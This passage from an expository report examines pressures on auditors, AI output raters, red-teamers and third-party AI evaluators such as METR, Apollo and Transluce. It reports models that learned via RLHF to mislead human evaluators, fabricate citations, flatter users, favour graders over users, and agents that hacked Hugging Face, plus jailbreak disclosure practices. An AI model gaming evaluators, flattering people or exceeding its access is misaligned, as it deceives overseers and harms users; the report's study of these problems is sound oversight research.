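Companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their financial statements. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, the US Congress kept that arrangement but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies. Levies on public companies and brokers fund the board, so audit firms don't pay their own inspector. Like Gujarat, the United States added back-checks, but it didn't assign auditors randomly or pay them from a pool of fees.

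The evidence that inspection helps is encouraging but observational. Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were open to inspection with those whose auditors were not. Companies with inspectable auditors received more warnings that they might fail and more reports of weak financial controls, and they showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. However, countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, and more warnings could mean that auditors had become more defensive rather than more accurate. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

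Inspections work less well if the inspected firm knows where the inspectors will look. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect and had revised the paperwork for some of those audits. The lists came through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. The same risk would apply to back-checks of AI evaluators if their staff often moved to developers.

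Mandatory rotation makes a company change its audit firm after a set number of years. An auditor who must leave soon has less future income to protect, but a new one knows less about the business. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of rotation before the 2002 reform, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not require it. The European Union has generally required large listed companies to change firms after ten years, with extensions in some cases.

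Research on auditor rotation is mixed. In a laboratory experiment, Nicholas Dopuch, Ronald King and Rachel Schwartz found that rotation made people playing auditors less willing to favour management. Studies of real audits are less encouraging. In Spain, which had a rotation law from 1988 to 1995, Emiliano Ruiz-Barbadillo and co-authors found no evidence that the law made auditors more willing to warn about failing companies. In Italy, Mara Cameran and co-authors found that new auditors worked longer hours in their first year, but the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than later.

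Gujarat's old system limited an audit firm to three years at each plant, yet false passes were still widespread. Rotation ends an auditor's relationship with one client, but an auditor known for leniency can find another. Random assignment more directly removes the incentive to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's books. Longer assignments would probably suit audits of AI developers too.

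### An institute funded by both sides

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), an American nonprofit, tries to balance opposing interests by taking money from both sides. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. For most of its history, each has provided about half of HEI's core funding. The EPA needs evidence that can support regulation, while manufacturers bear much of the cost if the evidence leads to stricter limits.

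The institute is set up to keep its funders from influencing its conclusions. An independent board governs it, and a committee of scientists selects and oversees the research. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results. The institute then publishes the study and the review together, whether or not the findings suit the funders.

HEI's best-known test came after the EPA proposed limits on fine particles in the 1990s. The agency relied heavily on two studies, one of six American cities and one of American Cancer Society volunteers, that linked these particles to early death. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised participants they would keep confidential. The six-cities researchers and the Cancer Society gave the data to HEI, which chose an outside team under the statistician Daniel Krewski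 to check both studies.

In 2000, the team largely confirmed the original results. The six-cities study had found a death rate 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted, and the new analysis found 28%. For the Cancer Society study, the estimate rose from 17% to 18%. The team also found that the link was stronger among people with less education, and that sulphur dioxide was associated with deaths too, which made it harder to attribute the deaths to particles alone.

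HEI's reanalysis gave the EPA a stronger scientific case, but it did not persuade opponents who objected to relying on confidential data at all. In 2013, a U.S. House committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data, and in 2018 the agency itself proposed limiting its use of studies whose data were not public.

Nobody has measured whether joint funding makes HEI's conclusions more accurate. No similar institute with a single funder exists for comparison, and any competent team with access to the data might have produced a successful reanalysis. Joint funding also lets each side threaten to withdraw its half. HEI's separate review committee and commitment to publish may matter more than the balance of money, but no study has separated their effects. HEI's design is therefore useful to copy from, but it is only weak evidence that balanced funding makes conclusions more impartial.

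### Why Gujarat suited the remedy

The Gujarat trial had advantages that most evaluators lack. Pollution is measurable, so a back-checker could repeat the auditor's measurement at the same pipe, using the same procedure, and compare the results. There were 42 audit firms in the first year, enough that random assignment was meaningful and the regulator didn't depend on any one firm. The regulator also had real power over the plants. It had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten in the year before the trial, and a plant that refused an audit risked closure.

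The trial was less informative about opposing pressures, because the plants wanted low readings and nobody offered auditors money for high ones. The accuracy bonus should have discouraged errors in both directions, but the researchers did not test it against a party that wanted a plant to fail.

Some AI evaluations come close to these conditions. A second team can rerun a test of hacking ability on the same model with the same scoring rule. The trial is moderately strong evidence that expecting such a check would make the first team report more accurately, though it gives no reliable estimate of how much. A back-check is less useful when the verdict is a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable, because two evaluators may disagree without either being wrong. Random assignment would achieve little if only two or three organisations had the skills for the work, or if developers could refuse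 the evaluator they drew, much as they could quietly leave METR's pilot assessment.

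## What pressures act on people who review AI outputs and on red-teamers?

When people who review AI outputs have too little time to judge them carefully, they can be tempted to skip the checking, as Gujarat's underpaid auditors were.

Some reviewers work in organisations that use AI, where they approve or overturn its recommendations about particular people, such as patients or benefit claimants. A bad approval can harm someone immediately. Other reviewers are raters, whose scores developers use to train models. A single bad rating barely changes a model, but a whole workforce with the same bias can change it a lot.

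### Raters and their deadlines

Large technology companies outsource much of their rating work. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries for data work. The technology companies still influence conditions at these firms by pushing down prices, setting tight deadlines and moving contracts between vendors.

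凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), a 2026 Chinese news report, describes the experience of a writer called Katya. She worked for Mercor, a training-data company whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. She had to install monitoring software, and managers never told her whose model she was training. Her project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone it was over. When Mercor next offered her work, grading chatbot conversations, it was a Sunday evening and the induction call started in 45 minutes. She joined and worked until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the report, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

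Raters who work on Google's models through the contractor GlobalLogic start at $16 an hour, or $21 for "super raters". Ten people who train Google's AI told the Guardian that their deadlines kept getting tighter and that they thought the product was unsafe, according to excerpts in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among American data workers, and warns that confidentiality agreements discourage them from acting together. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports that underpaid data labelers in Kenya have formed their own association.

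Workers' accounts agree closely about deadlines and insecurity, though those who talk to a reporter or a union may be unhappier than the rest. The accounts contain much less evidence about how these conditions affect scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) examined the strain on data workers and concluded that direct evidence about the people who rank model answers "remains limited". It is still unknown whether that strain systematically changes their rankings.

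The effect of a deadline on raters seems to depend on the task. A hurried rater choosing between two answers will probably prefer whichever looks better at a glance. If the job is to flag harmful answers and explain each flag, time pressure favours passing an answer, because only flags need an explanation. Raters also know that other workers will check their scores, so they have a reason to guess what score the checker would give. Pressure to fail answers probably reaches raters mainly through their instructions, which a developer can tighten after bad publicity or a lawsuit.

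The comparison with Gujarat is a moderately strong reason to expect careless ratings when raters have too little pay or time for the job. A labelling firm could test whether raters balance their verdicts, as hockey referees do, by showing different raters the same answers in different orders.

### Answers shaped to win approval

AI developers train models on a large scale to win human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model toward outputs with high predicted ratings. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, training will make the model produce more of them.

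*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early case in which people watched pairs of video clips of a simulated robot claw and chose the clip where the claw came closer to grasping an object. They saw the claw from only one angle, so the system learned to hold it between the camera and the object, where it only seemed to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

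Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether the same thing happens with text. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long reading passages and 10 students to judge computer programs. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the model arguing for one of them. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on the general preferences of chatbot users and another trained on judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled what human evaluators checked.

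| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

RLHF hardly made the models more accurate, but people approved their outputs more often. With the task-specific reward, the readers did worse than chance. They were already wrong more than 40% of the time before RLHF, so three minutes was barely enough to judge even the original answers.

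Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements, and the evaluators spent as much time on outputs from after RLHF as on those from before, so laziness does not explain the change. After RLHF, the reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to follow but passed the tests evaluators thought of. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

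The experiment used two small models that are now old. With only ten programmers, the rise in their errors was barely statistically significant. The time limits were strict, but many real ratings are made even faster. Wen and colleagues note that public comparison sites often collect judgements from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each.

These errors are not shifts as defined earlier, because a shift is a difference between two verdicts on the same evidence, and training changes the evidence. A rater could have a secure job, no quota and no reason to favour anyone, and still approve more wrong answers than before. Protecting the rater's independence would not reduce these errors, but more time or better tools for checking might.

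Later research has mostly supported the concern that people reward the wrong qualities. Much of it is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred.

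*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that people rated a blunt, "objective" version of a model lower on respect, satisfaction and trust than the ordinary version, but rated the ordinary version about as highly as two deliberately sycophantic ones. Raters may punish bluntness more than they reward extra flattery, or the ordinary version may already have been flattering enough.

Flattery also doesn't always make advice worse. The ordinary model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it made more accurate choices on average when there was a right answer. But those people were seeking advice, whereas a rater's job is to notice wrong answers.

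Citations are a good place to look for approval-seeking, because a false one looks as good as a real one until someone checks it. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to openly available models at different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. Asking for sources made the later versions fabricate much more, but had no such effect on most of the early ones. Naboulsi also built an automated scorer that used only surface features of the citations. It scored the later versions higher 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more.

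A rater who counts sources without opening them would make the same mistake. But Naboulsi did not vary the reward during training, so the experiment can't show that raters' approval caused the fabrication. The later models may simply have been better at following the instruction to give sources.

A company may overrule expert reviewers who notice a problem if users seem to like the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using a version trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the new version was slightly "off", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), but the company released it because standard tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw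 it within days.

The testers' judgement does not seem to have shifted, but OpenAI gave it less weight than the users' approval. OpenAI described the release as "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. This promise gives testers more influence, so managers who want to launch have more reason to argue with them.

### Staff who can overrule the system

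A caseworker or doctor who checks an AI recommendation can face pressure from both sides. A manager may want the case closed quickly, while the person it affects can complain, appeal, sue or talk to a reporter. Agreeing with the system is usually easier, since an override tends to need a written reason. It may also feel safer, because only a reviewer who agreed can share the blame with the software. Fear of liability could push reviewers the other way if courts start to hold professionals responsible for following bad advice.

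Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many used in hiring, lending, policing and public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or protects reviewers whose overrides slow the work down, though one could argue that real authority and support require both.

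*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight works only if errors are detectable, the overseer can identify them, and the available interventions are effective. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. For example, if an organisation sends people only the cases where the system has low confidence, they won't catch the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

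Experiments suggest that overseers often miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy also fell, from about 82% to 46%.

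The pattern extends beyond images. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed automation bias, deferring to it even when it was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct advice helped, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than when they worked alone. The same review finds that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that showing them the system's reasons does not reliably help.

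A similar problem occurs in legal decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided pretrial cases with and without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make them more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in their decisions.

Measuring automation bias by how often people agree with an AI can overstate it, because people may agree with a recommendation that is right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, used this measure. The mammogram study is more convincing because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong.

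Behaviour at work may also differ from behaviour in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot's assessments from those of doctors who had not, so there was no sign that doctors simply copied the assessments. The trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious mistake.

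These experiments varied the machine's advice but not what a manager or complainant wanted, so they can't show how much pressure from either affects a reviewer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider field for relying mostly on artificial tasks and conceptual arguments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, however, that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, which suggests that it matters whom the reviewer answers to.

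Studies of referees and judges can fill part of this gap. Referees may treat crowd noise as a clue when they are unsure. A system's recommendation is also a clue, usually a better one than crowd noise, so it is sensible for reviewers to rely on it somewhat. Research on judges gives moderate reason to expect larger shifts in reviewers' decisions when they have more discretion and one kind of mistake is more likely to become a scandal. Reviewers whose supervisors check only their overrides may override the system less often, much as tennis umpires called more balls in when wrong "out" calls became more awkward to correct.

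### Red-teamers and the developers who grade them

Some red-teamers work for the developer as employees or contractors, and others test released models uninvited. Employees depend on the developer for their salary, and contractors depend on it for their next job. Uninvited red-teamers can choose their own targets, but they usually need an account that the developer can close. Hardly any research compares the verdicts of the three groups.

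Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who both do invited testing, write about jailbreaks in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Jailbreaks are ways to get past the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Applicants need the company's approval and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss even flaws it has already fixed. Some bounty programmes are open for only a month or two and cover a narrow set of problems.

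Developers also decide how serious each finding is, often by criteria that outsiders can't see. They have a reason to grade severity low, because they like to announce that a model withstood outside testing. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even there, developers listen to findings but dispute their severity and decide for themselves when to fix the problems. Red-teamers also benefit from high grades, because a more serious finding earns them more money or respect. Their complaints about grading are therefore good evidence that the two sides disagree, but weaker evidence about which side is usually right.

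Bounties and publicity put pressure on red-teamers to report failures. A bounty typically pays for a successful jailbreak but not for a careful search that finds none. Dewatripont and Tirole's model of advocates suggests that this can be useful, because someone who earns money only by finding a flaw will look hard for one. The developer can usually check a jailbreak by repeating it, so a red-teamer would gain little by inventing one, but it is easier to exaggerate the severity of a real one.

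A red-teamer's finding can have very large consequences. The US government cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch in 2026 after reports of a hacking-related jailbreak, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Such a response gives red-teamers who want attention a reason to publicise their findings, and gives developers a strong reason to keep them quiet. These pressures did not obviously cancel out. Anthropic later opened an unpaid reporting channel for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5 that requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing. Its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks kept the stricter terms.

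The experiment on forensic experts hired by opposing sides is a moderately strong reason to expect some contracted red-teamers to rate a flaw as less serious than a neutral tester would. Researchers could run a similar experiment by giving red-teamers the same findings, telling some that a developer had hired them and others that a campaign group had, and comparing their ratings.

### Uninvited red-teamers and the safe harbour

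An uninvited red-teamer may break a developer's rules simply by testing for harmful outputs. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers and reported, from the experiences of researchers they knew, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often, and repeatedly shut out an artist who was investigating whether its system copied existing work. Researchers could also face lawsuits under American laws on computer hacking and on bypassing copyright protections.

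These risks influence which flaws people look for. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose less sensitive problems, delay their work or share results only with close contacts. These accounts are the closest we have to direct evidence that pressure affects red-teamers mainly by keeping them from pursuing some leads. They come from informal conversations among researchers who kept doing the work, so they leave out anyone the risks deterred completely.

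Career hopes also put pressure on red-teamers. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* mentions that researchers may fear hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test. Career hopes seem to have influenced American appeals judges too. But a red-teamer might also impress a future employer by finding a serious flaw.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tested its model in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close that person's account. A university or other outside body could approve researchers in advance, or the developer could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The developer should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time.

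Criminals could pose as researchers to claim these protections. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on conduct, so anyone who claimed it would have to show afterwards that they had followed the rules. This should work for the legal promise, but it is harder to apply to the technical one, because a developer has to decide whether to close a suspicious account before it knows what the user intends. A company's promise also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution, which only governments can limit.

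Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes a follow-up proposal from that year for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers, and a centre that would pass reports to every affected developer and track the repairs. Longpre complained that researchers either emailed a developer privately and heard no more, or shamed it on social media. A reliable reporting channel might make it harder for developers to bury a finding and reduce red-teamers' temptation to dramatise it.

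*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reporting tool that can send one report to several developers and public databases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the organisations that helped develop the tool. Of the 12 existing reporting systems surveyed in the paper, nine allowed public disclosure but only three accepted anonymous reports. Anonymity would matter most to a red-teamer who fears losing an account or a job offer.

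HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for other organisations, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. CyberScoop reports that they must also support researchers who face third-party claims over authorised work. Adoption is voluntary, and each organisation turns on the protection for its own programme.

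Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete ways for red-teamers to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI either had no disclosure programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. SpaceXAI does give an email address for such problems, but Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply after using it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

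It is not yet clear whether safe harbours change what red-teamers find or report. Organisations can adopt HackerOne's version at different times, so researchers could compare the number and seriousness of reports before and after each organisation adopts it. If reports on sensitive topics rose compared with programmes that had not yet adopted it, that would suggest fear had been deterring red-teamers.

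## How do developers, governments and critics press on third-party AI auditors?

A third-party auditor needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model or how the company monitors it, while red-teamers can attack a released model without permission. This gives developers more power over auditors than over most other evaluators. The most direct evidence of the effects of that power comes from the auditors' own accounts.

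Pressure can change an auditor's conclusion or what the auditor examines and publishes. An arrangement that allows either doesn't show that influence has occurred. Auditors have documented some influence on what they publish. No confirmed case of a changed conclusion is publicly known, though one would be hard to detect.

### METR's account of its own constraints

METR published its pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in May 2026, and none of the companies had a right to approve the final report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, under which it had to submit some reports for approval. But in its next evaluation of a single model, published a month later, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about GPT-5.6 Sol.

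The companies in the pilot had other ways to affect the report. They could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. The published report omits several details that supported its main claims, with no note that they were removed. The companies also saw a draft a week before publication, and METR then made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on safety or capability.

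METR admitted that it had also contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims, which is documented evidence of influence on what an auditor published. The admission is credible because it reflects badly on METR, but it is much weaker evidence of how large the influence was. METR itself judged which claims were too weak or irrelevant to print, and an auditor under no pressure would have cut some of them too. The influence explains only the omission of claims that METR would have printed if it had not needed the company's goodwill.

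The missing comparisons may matter more than the missing details, because customers and regulators could use a ranking to reward the safer companies. But any company could leave the pilot silently, and one that expected to rank last would have had good reason to. The decision-maker in Milgrom and Roberts's model would treat a withdrawal as bad news, but readers could not have done so, because they would not have known that a fifth company had taken part and left. Keeping all four companies in the pilot may therefore have required avoiding comparisons.

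One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That is probably true while audits are voluntary, but companies also benefit from METR's reputation, and its approval would be worth little to them if METR never withheld it.

### Unfavourable verdicts on Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports partly test whether an auditor can criticise a company it depends on for access. In the first review, from October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

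Anthropic's February 2026 report assessed the risk of a catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automated AI research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. After Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR published an updated review alongside the original. Both reviews have an appendix that describes the review process and how the two versions differ.

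Publishing both versions lets outsiders compare an auditor's verdict before and after the developer responded. If the second verdict is milder, they can check whether the developer supplied new evidence or only objected. The comparison can't reveal pressure that softened the first version, but it is more informative than an auditor's assurance that nothing important changed.

Anthropic's report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used Anthropic's models. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. This leaves a gap in what auditors check, because a developer could pass a review of its redactions by summarising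 sensitive evidence instead of including and redacting it.

In November 2026, METR contradicted Anthropic more directly, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration in its models' progress. METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought that AI help with research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic justified its heavy redactions by saying that the evidence could help other developers speed up.

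Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would help a rival. But the redactions weaken the auditor's position. A developer that disputes an unfavourable verdict can complain that the published evidence is thin, even though it withheld the rest. Readers have to rely on METR's reputation for the parts of its work they would most like to check.

Anthropic does not seem to have punished METR for the unfavourable review in May. METR lists a September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 as a partnership, and Anthropic provided internal data for the November assessment. Developers may find it embarrassing to drop a well-known auditor just after it criticised them. A smaller group might fare worse, and outsiders would seldom hear about an auditor that a developer never invited back.

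These verdicts are good evidence that METR can criticise a company it depends on. They don't show that its judgement is unaffected by that dependence, because an unfavourable verdict could have been harsher without it.

### OpenAI's embedded pilots

An auditor who tests only a finished model can miss problems that appear during its development. OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, then argued that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) called for outside evaluators with the same access as employees, partly because risk can depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model.

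Anthropic had already promised such a programme, and Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. The table draws on Apollo's and Transluce's announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions of the work.

| Organisation | What it will assess | Team or access |
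|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI could detect this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Saved versions of the model, training records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Onsite staff for six weeks from early December |
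| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software |

METR can set its own priorities, but only within the chosen training run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the extra help but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

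Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one agreement. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

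A company has good reasons to vet people who will work near its unreleased models, but it could also use vetting to keep out a known critic. The brokerage firms that Egan and colleagues studied struck candidates to get friendlier arbitrators. This is a modest reason to watch how developers use their power to approve auditors. If OpenAI published the number of people it rejected, without their names, misuse would be easier to notice.

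Like METR, Transluce and its staff take no payment for their work, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides equipment and a temporary workspace. Anthropic is paying Accenture, which also agreed in 2025 to help sell Claude to its business clients and so has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce therefore protects formal independence better than Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture as far as payment is concerned, but both companies keep control of access.

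### What the assessors can publish

Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it before release and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI, and Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also approach the committee directly.

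A stricter rule covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one, but it cannot publish results about any of them. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its developers while the released models behaved well, the public report would cover only the released models, but the committee would receive the complete findings. That protects against managers hiding a problem from the board, but it leaves the public dependent on the board to act.

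Under the agreement terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that someone turned off a monitoring system for a week. If Apollo has access to the logs, it can look for a gap. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the remark before publishing it, and companies are less willing to confirm remarks that embarrass them.

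The rule has a legitimate purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may know only some of the facts. As a partial remedy, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to attest and can explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then take the refusal into account, which they could not have done if a company had quietly left METR's pilot.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protects Apollo's conclusions better than its evidence, so readers might learn that training had encouraged a model to undermine its controls without seeing any of the data. Apollo plans two public reports, each listing questions it could not assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to explain these limits as an essential part of the deal.

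Developers can also influence auditors through the timing of publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before the findings appear. A delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but it can also push a critical report past the launch of the model it describes. If OpenAI fixes the problem in the meantime, the auditor may fairly soften its verdict. Readers need to know both the original finding and the date of the fix to tell whether the auditor responded to the fix or yielded to pressure.

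OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which usually stop someone from moving directly between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. A cooling-off period could have applied to the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment. But it only delays the reward, and even a far from certain prospect of promotion influenced American appeals judges who hoped for a seat on the Supreme Court. A delay of a few months would probably do little to discourage an evaluator who wanted a long career at a developer.

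### The dispute over access

Critics mainly object that the assessors' access is too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx argued that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

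OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and OpenAI has a process for giving statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covered the tools and models most important for checking safety claims.

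Both sides may be right about different things. Access to training records could let METR answer a question about a particular run very well, but it would not help METR find a worse problem in a run nobody had offered to show it. An auditor's accuracy on the chosen questions is a poor guide to what it overlooked, as with the violations that NBA referees missed. The NBA comparison illustrates the danger but can't show how likely it is at OpenAI.

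Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks it is good that OpenAI did anything without being forced to, but he thinks the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between developers and the government, and did not mention the promise.

Apollo accepted narrower access in November than it had called necessary in September. Lowering standards to gain access is yielding to pressure, but accepting limited access as a first step and describing the limits may simply be practical. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI counts somewhat in its favour. The two jointly reported that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader preferred over what users had asked for. This finding was unflattering to OpenAI, although OpenAI chose to take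 part in the research.

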